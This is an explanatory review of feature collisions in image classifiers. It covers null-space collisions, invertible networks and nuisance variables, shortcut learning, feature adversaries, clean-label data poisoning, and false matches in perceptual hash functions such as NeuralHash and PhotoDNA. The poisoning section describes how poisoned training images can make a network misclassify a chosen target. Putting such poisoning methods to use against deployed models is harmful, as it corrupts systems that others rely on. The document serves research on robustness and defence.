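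Ozbulak and colleagues suggest that such counts could measure adversarial risk. The results in their supplement give little reason to expect this, because the counts hardly change between networks that differ greatly in robustness. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 have a first-layer nullity of 83, against 84 for the ordinary version, and VGG-16 has 0 in both versions. Liu and colleagues found the opposite relation when they fine-tuned transformers to ignore a wider range of added noise, which made them more robust to attack.

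### Do the null vectors fit into an image?

In a vision transformer the patches do not overlap, so an attacker can add a different null vector to each one. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches, and in DeiT-Tiny each patch has 576 null dimensions. The null vectors therefore span 196 × 576 = 112,896 of the image's 150,528 dimensions, or three quarters, and adding any combination of them has no effect on anything the network computes. Liu and colleagues show an example of a transformer giving identical predictions for a photograph with and without such noise.

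Convolutional networks are different because their patches overlap. ResNet-50's first layer processes patches of 7 by 7 pixels, spaced two pixels apart, so each pixel away from the edges belongs to between 9 and 16 patches. Adding a null vector to one patch also changes the neighbouring patches, and those changes must be null vectors too for the layer's output to stay the same.

The simplest version of the null-space search puts the same vector φ into every window. The image must then repeat every two pixels in both directions, so 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 numbers determine the whole pattern. All 63 of the layer's independent outputs per window must be zero, and 63 conditions on 12 numbers normally have no solution except a blank pattern.

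The outcome is the same even if different windows use different null vectors. The whole layer turns 150,528 numbers into 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816, so a change to the image that leaves the layer's entire output the same has to satisfy more than five times as many equations as it has unknowns. AlexNet's first layer also outputs more numbers than it takes in, 193,600, despite having 299 null vectors per patch.

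The nullity in the table therefore describes the matrix that acts on single patches, not the layer that acts on a whole image. *Exact Feature Collisions in Neural Networks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, defines a convolution's input size as the number of values in the "unfolded" patches, where overlapping pixels appear many times. Adding a null vector to that list of values gives an exact collision, but the altered list may not correspond to any image. The supplement nevertheless states that the patterns for ResNet-50 can be added directly to images.

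This argument rests on a count of dimensions and is not a published refutation. Trained filters are not random, and if all 64 responded weakly to some fine pattern, adding that pattern to an image would produce a near collision with the original. Computing the null space of the whole layer, as Puthawala and colleagues do for convolutions, would settle the question. The count also covers only the first layer. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features at its second-to-last layer, so collisions must exist there, but finding them takes a search like the one Li and colleagues used.

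Even when the null-space search works, the published examples mostly look like photographs covered in noise. Ozbulak and colleagues increase β until the object is unrecognisable, and the prediction stays the same. The classifier is wrong to label such an image confidently, but the image is not an invariance-based adversarial example as Tramèr and colleagues define it, because it would have to belong to another recognisable class. Measures of image similarity that compare network features fail to detect the noise. LPIPS, for example, gives a distance of zero between a photograph and its colliding copy if it uses the same network, however heavy the noise.

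### Images made of whole numbers

So far the pixels could take any value, but image files store only whole numbers from 0 to 255. Null vectors generally have fractional entries, so saving the altered image rounds its pixels and the collision is no longer exact. The effect is usually small. In the classifier for 3s and 8s, rounding all 784 pixels would typically shift the score of +2 by about 0.003. Cutting off values below 0 or above 255 causes a larger error, which limits how large a multiple of a null vector can be added to an image.

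Exact collisions between storable images must still exist, because there are 2 to the power 1,204,224 possible images of 224 by 224 pixels, and 1,000 logits of 32 bits each have at most 2 to the power 32,000 different values. The same argument is of almost no use for a single patch in DeiT-Tiny, because the patch holds 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits and its 192 outputs also hold 192 × 32 = 6,144 bits.

Knowing that a collision exists does not help anyone find it. Cryptography depends on functions that are "collision resistant", meaning that collisions exist but no efficient algorithm finds one. *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a neural layer can have this property. It excludes continuous inputs, because the null space makes the problem trivial for them. In its model, the weights are random, the input is a list of n values,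 and the output is a list of m values, with each value either +1 or −1. If m is smaller than n, collisions must exist. The paper looks for pairs of inputs that differ in a fixed share of their positions, which excludes near-copies.

The answer depends on the activation function. If the function is constant above some threshold κ, and both κ and the ratio m/n are small enough, a simple algorithm succeeds. It first gives the two inputs opposite values in a block of positions, so that they differ. From then on it gives both inputs the same value at each position, choosing the sign that best raises the weighted sums that are still too low. To do so it keeps reducing

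Φ = (1/m) Σ exp(−λsᵢ),

where sᵢ is the smaller of the two inputs' sums at unit i and λ is a constant. Low sums dominate Φ, so they get the most attention. Once every sum for both inputs is above κ, the function is flat and the outputs are equal.

The method also works on a random ReLU layer without constant terms. Reversing all the signs makes every sum negative, so ReLU outputs all zeros for both inputs. Li and colleagues used the same flat region, but the task here is easier because the algorithm chooses both inputs, while they had to match a given target.

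The problem becomes hard if the activation function switches between +1 and −1 many times, at random thresholds spread over a wide enough range. Benedetti and colleagues proved that "online" algorithms, which fix the input one position at a time, then succeed with a probability that shrinks exponentially as n grows. They showed that a group of colliding pairs cannot all lie at intermediate distances from one another. If an online algorithm is run on several problems that share their first columns of weights, its answers agree on the shared part and differ afterwards, which would put them at exactly the intermediate distances that were ruled out.

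The proof covers only online algorithms, and hardness against other efficient methods remains a conjecture. An earlier paper, *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025), gives some numerical support for a related model. It studied a function that oscillates at regular intervals, and two kinds of attack failed even before the predicted barrier. The colliding objects there are two sets of weights that give the same labels to all the data, but the equations are the same if weights and inputs swap roles.

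None of this protects an image classifier. Its activation functions do not oscillate in this way, its pixels have 256 levels instead of two, and an attacker needs only nearly equal features, which gradient-based searches can already find.

### Collisions between ordinary photographs

All the collisions described so far came from a search or a calculation. Ozbulak and colleagues note that collisions can also arise naturally, but leave open how often they do. Exact collisions in a first layer probably almost never arise this way, because two photographs would have to differ by precisely a null vector, and camera images vary in too many unrelated ways for that.

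Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images, so counting dimensions does not settle whether different photographs collide in later layers. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* points out that a layer can have collisions in general but none among the inputs it actually receives. *Injectivity of ReLU-layers* (2024) finds that whether a layer has collisions depends on the region the data come from, and that this is hard to check in practice.

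Puthawala and colleagues use the following result in their proofs. If the data form a smooth enough surface of k dimensions, a random linear projection to 2k + 1 or more numbers almost surely keeps all the surface's points distinct. So 2,048 features could separate every photograph if photographs varied in no more than 1,023 independent ways. But a classifier is trained to give the same answer to different photographs of the same class, so its later layers may bring together images that a random projection would keep apart.

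## Why does training let a classifier ignore what people notice?

Training checks only whether a classifier's final label is right, so it doesn't determine which differences between pictures the network may discard. Jacobsen and colleagues wanted to see what an accurate network discards in practice. This is hard in an ordinary network because whatever the layers discard is gone before the logits appear, so they built a classifier that discards nothing.

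### A classifier that runs backwards

The "fully invertible RevNet" outputs as many numbers as it takes in, and its exact input can be calculated from its output. Its simplest building block splits its input into two halves, *a* and *b*. It keeps *a* unchanged and replaces *b* with *b* + G(*a*), where G can be any neural network. Because *a* is unchanged, the step can be undone by computing G(*a*) again and subtracting it from the second half. Stacking these blocks produces a deep network that can be run in reverse.

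For a task with C classes, C of the outputs are the logits, z_s. The remaining outputs are the "nuisance variables", z_n, and the prediction does not depend on them. For an image of a digit made up of 784 numbers, the network outputs 10 logits and 774 nuisance variables. The name suggests that these variables hold only irrelevant detail, such as the slant of a digit, and the experiments tested whether that is true.

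Making the network reversible reduced its accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, its first choice was wrong for 29.50% of the validation images, compared with 28.70% for VGG19, 30.43% for ResNet-18 and 24.70% for ResNet-50.

Because the network runs backwards, it can produce collisions without any search. "Metameric sampling" takes the logits of image A and the nuisance variables of image B and computes the image that has both:

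x_met = F⁻¹(z_s of A, z_n of B)

Here F⁻¹ is the network run in reverse. The new image has exactly the same logits as A. If the logits captured everything that makes A a member of its class, the new image should show an object of that class with some of B's incidental details.

### What the combined images looked like

Jacobsen and colleagues began with the adversarial spheres, in 100 dimensions and with radii of 1 and 10. After training on 500,000 points, the network made no errors on 100,000 new ones. But in the plane through a data point and its metameric sample, they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

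A classifier they wrote by hand shows how perfect accuracy can hide such a gap. It computes the radius from every coordinate except the last. On the outer sphere, the squares of the 100 coordinates add up to 100, so leaving one out typically lowers the measured radius from 10 to about 9.95. That is still above the dividing line of 5.5, so the classifier gets the point right. But changing the last coordinate of a point on the inner sphere to about 9.95 moves the point to the outer sphere, and the classifier still assigns it to the inner one. Random points almost never have nearly all their length in one coordinate, so neither the training data nor an ordinary test set would expose the error.

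On MNIST and ImageNet, the combined images looked like B, the source of the nuisance variables, but had the logits of A. The method could attach practically any visible content to any set of logits. The evidence for this is a set of sample images, some with coloured artifacts, which no panel of people labelled. On MNIST, the nuisance variables were also enough to identify the digit, although the network never used them for its predictions. A new classifier trained on them alone misread 0.34% of test digits, slightly fewer than the 0.39% misread using the logits.

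Ordinary networks behave similarly, so the effect does not depend on invertibility. For a standard ResNet-152, which is not invertible, the team adjusted the pixels of one image over 3,000 gradient steps until its 1,000 logits nearly matched those of another. The adjusted images kept their own content, even though the team set no limit on how much the pixels could change.

For ordinary photographs, Jacobsen and colleagues went too far in concluding that the logits contain only a small fraction of the information people use to tell classes apart. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an image generator to rebuild 64-by-64 pictures from the logits of a standard ResNet-152. The rebuilt pictures generally had the right colours, textures and backgrounds, but not the exact positions or number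 of objects. Four people compared them with pictures rebuilt from the logits of an adversarially trained ResNet-152, and judged the latter closer to the original in 76.5% of comparisons.

The two findings are compatible because the generator has learned what photographs look like and only has to find one that fits the logits, while a metameric sample need not be a typical photograph. A thousand logits may therefore be enough to tell most photographs apart and still be identical for a photograph and a constructed image.

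### Two copies of the same information

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to cross-entropy, the loss used to train most classifiers. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. Their argument uses mutual information, I(y; z), the number of bits of information z carries about the label y. With ten equally common digits, the label holds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits.

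An invertible network loses nothing, so its outputs together hold as much information about the label as the image does. The chain rule of information theory splits that total in two ways:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n)

The vertical bar means "given". I(y; z_n | z_s) is what the nuisance variables add for someone who already knows the logits.

Suppose that the image determines the digit and the logits contain all 3.32 bits. The first line is then 3.32 + 0, but the second line still depends on the nuisance variables. It is 0 + 3.32 if they contain nothing about the digit, and 3.32 + 0 if they contain a complete second copy of the 3.32 bits. Cross-entropy depends only on the logits, so it is equally low in both cases, and training doesn't favor either one.

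A second copy does harm when it comes from a different part of the picture. Imagine that every training image of a 7 has the same background texture. The network can compute its logits from the texture and send the shape of the digit to the nuisance variables, which the classifier does not use. If someone changes the digit and leaves the texture, the logits stay the same. If the texture disappears, the logits lose their information about the label, although the nuisance variables still contain the shape.

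### Penalising the second copy

The remedy is a loss that keeps label information out of the nuisance variables. A second, smaller network, the nuisance classifier, tries to predict the label from z_n alone. The "independence cross-entropy" is

minimise over θ, maximise over θ_nc: the average of −log p(y | z_s) + log q(y | z_n)

where θ is the main network's weights, θ_nc is the nuisance classifier's weights, and p and q are the probabilities that the two give to the correct label. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second rises as the nuisance classifier gets better. Training adjusts θ_nc to raise it and θ to lower it, which pushes label information out of z_n. Since an invertible network cannot destroy that information, it has to go to the logits. In practice the team added a further term that encourages the logits and nuisance variables to be independent and makes training more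 stable.

A theorem describes what success would bring when the images change from the training distribution D to an altered distribution D_Adv. It makes three assumptions:

- Training has worked completely, so that I(y; z_n) = 0 under D.
- The alteration does not make the nuisance variables more informative about the label.
- Knowing the nuisance variables does not make the logits more informative: I(y; z_s | z_n) ≤ I(y; z_s) under D_Adv.

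The last condition excludes cases like a label that is 1 when two random bits differ and 0 when they agree. Knowing only one of the bits doesn't help predict that label.

The first two assumptions give I(y; z_n) = 0 under D_Adv, so by the chain rule I(y; x) = I(y; z_s | z_n), which is at most I(y; z_s) by the last assumption. The logits z_s are computed from the image x, so they cannot contain more information about the label than x does, and I(y; x) must equal I(y; z_s). Under D_Adv, the logits therefore contain all the label information in the altered images.

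As stated, the theorem goes further and equates this amount with the information in the original images. That holds only if the alteration destroys no information overall, which the listed assumptions do not guarantee. The theorem is also about information, not accuracy. If the logits for 3 and 8 swapped places, they would hold as much information as before, but the classifier would get every 3 and 8 wrong.

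Training on MNIST did not achieve the complete success that the theorem assumes. With the new loss, the logits were as accurate as before, misclassifying 0.38% of test digits. A fresh classifier trained on the nuisance variables got 27.70% wrong, compared with 0.34% before and 90% for guessing. By Fano's inequality, which links error rates to information, a 27.70% error rate among ten equally common classes means that at least 1.6 of the 3.32 bits of label information remain. Jacobsen and colleagues take the higher error rate as a sign that most of this information has gone. In the published samples, changing the nuisance variables altered a digit's style but no longer turned it into a different digit.

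### A planted pixel

To test the loss on changed data, the team created shiftMNIST, in which each training image contains an extra clue to its class. In the binary version, the clue is a single pixel at the left edge, whose position indicates the digit. In the textured version, the clue is the type of background texture. The test images omit the pixel in the binary version and have randomly chosen textures in the textured version. All the networks had error rates of at most 0.53% on the training data. The table shows their errors on the changed test images.

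| Network and loss | Binary version | Textured version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, independence cross-entropy | 34.73% | 59.99% |

The paper highlights improvements of about 38 percentage points in the binary version and 28 in the textured one. Both are measured against the ResNet, so they combine the effects of a new loss and a new architecture. On the same invertible network, the new loss gave improvements of 22 and 14 points, so about half of the highlighted gain in the textured version came from the architecture.

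These results support the argument about the loss, because the same network behaved quite differently under the two losses. They also confirm that a network can ignore a digit that fills the picture when a single pixel predicts the label. Removing that pixel changes the answer while the digit stays readable, so the same network is also too sensitive. But an error rate of 35% is poor for digits that networks with ordinary training classify almost perfectly. The nuisance variables probably kept some label information here too. Moving information into the logits also doesn't ensure that the prediction depends on it. A network could encode the shape of the digit in small variations of its ten scores while the pixel still determines which score is largest.

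The method also needs a network that can run backwards, and few classifiers can. Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*, adapted it to ordinary convolutional networks and transformers. Their network produces a main representation and a nuisance representation, and in place of exact invertibility, a decoder has to rebuild the image from the two together. As before, a nuisance classifier is used to penalise label information in the nuisance part, and another network is used to penalise any dependence between the parts. On CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest standard corruptions, such as noise and fog, the error rate fell from 26.5% to 19.5%. This shows that the idea works without an invertible network, but corrupted images still show the same object, so the result does not show whether the network became better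 at noticing changes of content.

### Shortcuts

The planted pixel is an extreme case of what Geirhos and colleagues, including Jacobsen, call a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the usual test data but fails when conditions change. In one of their examples, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the locations, and did no better than guessing on test images where location no longer revealed the shape. Real data contain similar coincidences. A network for detecting pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia to make its predictions.

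Any classifier that relies on a shortcut is insensitive to something else in the image. One that relies on location gives the same answer to a star and a moon in the same corner, which is an invariance-based error. Geirhos and colleagues repeat the point that cross-entropy lets a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. However, the argument from two copies shows only that the loss permits this, not why the network so often picks the shortcut when the intended pattern would fit the training data just as well.

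Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain this for linear classifiers in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. In their task, one input always equals the label, +1 or −1. Another, the shortcut, is ten times as large but has the right sign in only 90% of the training examples. The other 298 inputs are random noise. A classifier that used only the reliable input would make no mistakes. The classifier they trained got all 1,000 training examples right, but when tested on examples where the shortcut usually had the wrong sign, it got fewer than 40% right.

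Gradient descent on cross-entropy favours the shortcut here because the classifier can use it with smaller weights. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, this training tends towards the smallest weights that give every training example a margin (the score in favour of the correct class) of at least 1. Reaching that margin takes a weight of 1 on the reliable input but only 0.1 on the shortcut. The shortcut fails on a tenth of the examples, but the classifier can fit those through chance patterns in the noise, and the total weight is still smaller than with the reliable input.

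The same analysis suggests a remedy that needs no second classifier. Puli and colleagues used losses that penalise margins above a set size, because a shortcut produces large margins where it works and small ones where it fails. They tested these losses on Waterbirds, a dataset that combines birds with land or water backgrounds. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network handles worst. The losses raised it from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, depending on the loss.

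The network's architecture contributes as well as the loss. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how well a pattern predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it. They trained networks on data with two patterns, one more predictive and the other more available. Linear networks stayed close to the best possible balance between the two. Adding just one hidden layer with ReLU biased the networks towards the more available pattern, and more layers strengthened the bias. In images with a coloured square and a larger coloured circle, a ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle even when the square predicted the label better.

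The apparent contradiction with the result for linear classifiers comes from a difference in the data. In the data of Puli and colleagues, a classifier can rely on the shortcut because it can use noise to fit the exceptions. The data of Hermann and colleagues contain only the two patterns and no separate noise inputs, so a linear network cannot do this. Shortcuts can therefore arise from the loss in a network with no hidden layers, and nonlinear layers add a further bias toward them.

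### When more data helps

Geirhos and colleagues warn that larger data sets rarely remove shortcuts. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a formula for when they should. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule p has a fixed cost L(p), the number of bits needed to describe it, and an average cost D(p) for each image whose label it predicts imperfectly. With N training images, the network should choose the rule with the smallest value of

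L(p) + N · D(p).

For example, suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits plus 0.5 bits per image, and the intended rule takes 1,100 bits plus 0.1 bits per image. The intended rule takes fewer bits in total only when there are more than 2,500 images.

They tested this on coloured digits that resemble shiftMNIST. The networks had to decide whether a digit was below or above 5. Colour was an easy but unreliable clue, and a pattern in the last column of pixels was a reliable clue that took many examples to learn. As the training set grew, networks switched from using colour to using shape, as the formula predicts. When the pixel patterns were informative enough, still more data made the networks switch from shape to the patterns, and they then performed worse on new kinds of data. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

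The agreement is less surprising than it looks because Marty and colleagues estimate a rule's complexity from how quickly a network learns it. The theory therefore predicts which of two patterns a network will use from how easily it learns each one separately. It also assumes that each rule uses only one kind of clue, while real networks mix them. For binary shiftMNIST, the formula suggests that more data would not help. The planted pixel always indicates the correct label and is easy to learn, so the formula never favors the shape of the digit.

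### Making a network account for the whole picture

The most direct recent test of the explanation changes what the network has to learn. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of a label given an image. A generative classifier estimates the probability of the image given each label and picks the label under which the image is most likely. It cannot stop at the background, because it has to account for the bird as well. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared the two on four sets of images and one of online comments. The generative classifiers did better on all five when the shortcut failed. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for ordinary training. (That baseline is far below the 70.8% of Puli and colleagues, probably in part because these networks all started from random weights.)

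They also measured how strongly individual examples pushed the network to change. With cross-entropy, the push from an example is proportional to the probability that the network gives to wrong labels. Once the network uses a shortcut to give the right label a probability of 0.999, the push on the logits is a thousandth of its maximum. When the task was to spot toxic comments, the push from examples that fitted the shortcut soon vanished in the ordinary classifier but did not fade in the generative one.

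In another experiment, they trained an ordinary text classifier to predict the words of each comment as well as its label, so that it had to learn about the whole input. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed, going from 35.7% to 35.4%. It improved only when the network had to relate the whole input to the label, as in the generative classifier, which reached 61.4%. So a network can represent everything in its input and still base its decision on a shortcut, as the invertible network did under cross-entropy.

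Generative classifiers have drawbacks. On the comments, accuracy under ordinary conditions fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. In a simplified version of the task, the generative method lost its advantage when the intended pattern was unreliable. Classifying an image also requires many runs of a large image generator, which Li, Kumar and Pathak consider impractical for now.

A fading push may sometimes help an ordinary classifier too. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that once the examples that fit a shortcut no longer push the network, the few that contradict it dominate training, and a capable network can then learn the intended pattern from them. In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, the classifier instead used noise to fit the exceptions, so the outcome depends on whether learning the intended pattern is easier than memorising the exceptions. The shiftMNIST training images contain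 no exceptions, because the planted clue is always right.

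## Can one image be both an adversarial example and a collision?

A network trained on shiftMNIST is too sensitive to one planted pixel and not sensitive enough to the digit. Jacobsen and colleagues make a stronger claim about single images. They argue that the same altered image can be an example of both failures, depending on which other image it is compared with. With D for the network's label and O for the oracle's, they write the altered image x′ in two ways:

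x′ = x₁ + Δ₁, with D(x′) ≠ D(x₁) and O(x′) = O(x₁)

x′ = x₂ + Δ₂, with D(x′) = D(x₂) and O(x′) ≠ O(x₂)

Let x₁ be a photograph of a dog that the network labels correctly, and let x′ be a slightly altered version that the network labels "cat". Compared with x₁, the prediction has changed but the true label has not, so x′ is a sensitivity-based adversarial example. Now let x₂ be a photograph of a cat that the network also labels correctly. The network gives x′ and x₂ the same label although one shows a dog and the other a cat, so compared with x₂, x′ is an invariance failure. This holds even though x′ was not made by altering x₂, because Δ₂ is just the difference between the two images. Jacobsen and colleagues call this switch from x₁ to x₂ a "change of reference". x′ can be reached from x₁ by a small change that crosses the network's decision boundary, or from x₂ by a large change that stays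 within the region labelled "cat".

### How much the argument proves

With no limit on distance, every misclassified image satisfies both equations, provided the network labels at least one image of each class correctly. For example, if the network labels a dog "cat", a correctly labelled dog can serve as x₁ and a correctly labelled cat as x₂. The misclassified image could be an ordinary blurry photograph that nobody has tampered with. Conversely, if the reference image is correctly labelled, either equation implies that the network misclassifies x′.

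Tramèr and colleagues illustrated this objection with the misread 8. Jacobsen and colleagues partly concede it, writing that adversarial examples with no restriction are hard to define as anything more than test errors. Their definition of sensitivity-based adversarial examples excludes natural mistakes by requiring that an algorithm made the image, but their definition of invariance-based ones doesn't include this requirement.

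A small enough limit on distance removes the overlap. Suppose that the same bound ε applies to both lines and that no change within ε alters any image's true label. Then x′ has the same true label as every x₂ within ε of it, so the second line can never hold. In the example, x′ may be within 8/255 of the original dog, but the cats are much further away, because two unrelated photographs nearly always differ by far more than 8/255 at some pixel. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the two failures are well separated under this assumption, but they show that some robust classifiers for MNIST use bounds large enough to violate it.

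The argument also relies on the loosest kind of match, a shared label. Suppose the network's scores for "dog" and "cat" are 9 and 4 on the original dog, 6.0 and 6.1 on the altered dog, and 2 and 11 on a typical cat. The altered dog and the cat get the same label, but the altered dog's scores are closer to the original dog's. Since the network has fewer features than pixels, some other input must share the altered dog's features, but that input might look like noise. An ordinary adversarial example therefore need not collide with any real photograph.

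To be both in a strict sense, an image has to be close to one image in pixels and to a different image in features.

### Images that borrow another image's features

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, built such images and called them feature adversaries. They started with a source image x_s and a guide image x_g, and looked for the image x that solves

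minimise ‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(x_g)‖² subject to ‖x − x_s‖∞ < δ

where φₖ(x) is the list of features at layer k. The bound δ keeps every pixel value close to the source, and the search moves the features towards those of the guide. No label appears in the problem. They usually set δ to 10 steps out of 255, slightly more than the common bound of 8.

Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet that turns 154,587 pixel values into 4,096 features at FC7, the layer just before the logits. The table shows the distance between the altered image's features and the guide's, as a fraction of the distance between the source's features and the guide's. An exact collision would give 0. The last column is for a network with random weights.

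| Largest change (δ) | Early layer (Conv2) | FC7 | FC7, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

These collisions are approximate, but at FC7 the distance from a feature adversary to its guide was much smaller than the usual distance between a photograph in the guide's class and its nearest neighbour. In a test of more than 20,000 pairs with δ at 5, the distance to the guide fell by at least 20% in 99.9% of them. In a test of 100 random pairs with δ at 10, the network gave the altered image the guide's label in 95 cases and never gave it the source's.

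Sabour and colleagues also compared feature adversaries with ordinary adversarial examples, which they made by searching only for a wrong label. Of the FC7 units active for either the altered image or its source, 39% were active for both when the altered image was an ordinary adversarial example, and 12% when it was a feature adversary. At the fifth convolutional layer, the figures were 70% and 33%. Ordinary adversarial examples therefore kept much more of the source's internal pattern, and their features were not especially close to those of any training image. This supports the distinction between sharing a label and sharing features.

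An image can also show both failures on one network but only one on another. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the feature adversaries, but usually didn't give them the guide's label. Such an image is still an adversarial example for the second network, but it probably no longer collides with the guide.

It is less clear why so small a change can move the features so far. Sabour and colleagues tested the near-linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues by running the search on a linear approximation of the network around the source image. The resulting images stayed at least about 80% of the original distance from the guide, so near-linearity does not seem to be enough to explain the effect. The results with random weights suggest that the architecture is partly responsible. They are weaker evidence about misclassification, because an untrained network has not learned any classes.

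The method sometimes failed on handwritten digits and low-resolution pictures. To match the features in these images, the team had to allow changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) reports a similar difficulty from testing feature adversaries on a classifier that compares an image's features with those of the training images. Many of the altered images, which were handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers, were ambiguous to people. If a person cannot tell whether a picture shows the source's digit or the guide's, the picture is not a clear case of either failure.

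Jacobsen and colleagues regard feature adversaries as equivalent to an approximate form of their metameric sampling. But only the pixel bound used by Sabour and colleagues ensures that the resulting image is also an adversarial example in the usual sense.

### Collisions planted in the training data

A feature adversary can also do harm as a training image. In the attack that Shafahi and colleagues call clean-label poisoning, the attacker wants the network to misclassify a particular image, the target, but cannot alter it. If the target is a fish, the attacker might make a "poison" that looks like a dog but has nearly the same features as the fish. The search for a poison balances the same two distances as the search for a feature adversary, but it penalizes pixel changes instead of setting a fixed bound on them.

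Because the pixel change is small, a person who checks the poison correctly labels it "dog". Training then pushes the network to answer "dog" for the poison's features. The untouched fish has almost the same features, and this collision causes the network to label it "dog" too.

In the first experiment, Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of InceptionV3, a network already trained on ImageNet, to tell dogs from fish. The training set had 1,800 photographs and one poison image. They repeated this with each of 1,099 test images as the target, and the network misclassified the target every time, with a median confidence of 99.6%. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2% from 99.5%, so checking accuracy would probably not have revealed the attack. An earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

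The perfect score is partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 training images, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues say that 100% success is not possible in general.

The attack was much harder when training could change every layer. In a small network for CIFAR-10, a single poison that looked like a frog but had an airplane's features did not work. Training changed the early layers so that the poison's features moved back near those of other frogs, while the airplane's stayed near those of other airplanes. A single correctly labelled image was enough to undo this collision. The ReLU polytopes described earlier show that an architecture can make some collisions unavoidable, but training can still separate a particular pair of images.

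To make the collision persist through training, the team used about 50 poisons and blended a faint copy of the target into each. The network then labelled a target bird "dog" in about 60% of trials. In a test with airplanes and frogs, the attack succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and on 70% of those the network had classified with the least confidence. These poisons are less pure collisions because they share some visible content with the target.

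Shafahi and colleagues compare the process to adversarial training. The poison is an adversarial example with its correct label, and training on it makes the network more resistant to frog images altered to pass as that airplane. As a side effect, the network labels the real airplane "frog".

A collision is specific to one network, so *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* uses several poisons whose features form the corners of a convex polytope around the target's features. The last layer divides feature space between two classes with a flat boundary. If all the corners are on the "dog" side, everything between them is too, including the target, so no single poison has to match it. This attack needs no access to the victim's weights, architecture or outputs. In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2021) developed a version that scales better and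 transfers better between networks.

### Both failures in image matching

Software that recognises copies of known pictures can fail in both ways, and the errors are easy to count. A perceptual hash function turns a picture into a short code, which should stay the same if someone resizes or compresses the picture but differ for a different picture. A missed copy is excess sensitivity, and a match between two different pictures is a collision. The oracle's task is simpler here because a person only has to judge whether two pictures are the same.

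NeuralHash, which Apple presented in 2021, uses a convolutional network to produce a 96-bit code. Apple planned to use it to find known images of child sexual abuse among users' photos, but withdrew the plan after criticism over privacy and security. Apple had reported three false matches in a test of 100 million images.

In Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021), Brad Dwyer looked for natural collisions, which occur between pictures that nobody has altered to make them collide. Dwyer found 595 matches between non-identical files among 1.43 million ImageNet pictures. Nearly all were correct, such as copies with a different size or watermark. Only two matches paired different things, a nail with a ski and a hatchet with a nematode worm. The article gives the error rate as two in 2 trillion pairs, but it counts each pair twice, so the rate is two in about 1 trillion. That is low, but an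 ideal 96-bit code would almost certainly have produced no collisions.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found a much higher rate for faces in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026). They hashed 202,599 photographs of celebrities and the same number of pictures without people. The faces produced 12 false matches, about 300 times the rate per pair that Dwyer found, and the other pictures produced none. The celebrity collection also contained at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates that should have matched. The table gives the results for the original faces and for blurred versions.

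| Faces | False matches | Pictures hashed before the first | Copies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not blurred | 12 | about 70,000 | 64.7% |
| Light blur | 12 | about 38,000 | 65.9% |
| Blur on the face only | 6 | about 70,000 | 77.3% |
| Medium blur | 126 | about 6,200 | 57.9% |
| Heavy blur | 270 | about 3,100 | 47.3% |

With an ideal code, the first collision would take about 2⁴⁸ pictures, or 281 trillion. The actual code produces one sooner, partly because many of its bits are not evenly split between 0 and 1 for faces. If that were the only problem, the first collision would still take about 12 trillion pictures. But the bits also tend to vary together, so the code distinguishes far fewer faces than its length suggests.

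The figures for missed copies are less reliable. They are one or two percentage points lower than the values calculated from the paper's own formula and counts, which give 66.3% for unblurred faces. The near-duplicates also include separate photographs of a person in almost the same pose, which a copy detector might reasonably treat as different. The test required identical codes, whereas Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say that Apple's design also accepts near matches. Accepting them would reduce missed copies but increase false matches.

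PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used hash function, counts two pictures as the same when the distance between their codes is below a threshold, so a higher threshold misses fewer copies but gives more false matches. On the unblurred faces, a threshold of 150 missed 24.1% of copies and gave one false match, while a threshold of 175 missed 17.8% and gave 32. PhotoDNA uses conventional image processing, so neither error is unique to neural networks.

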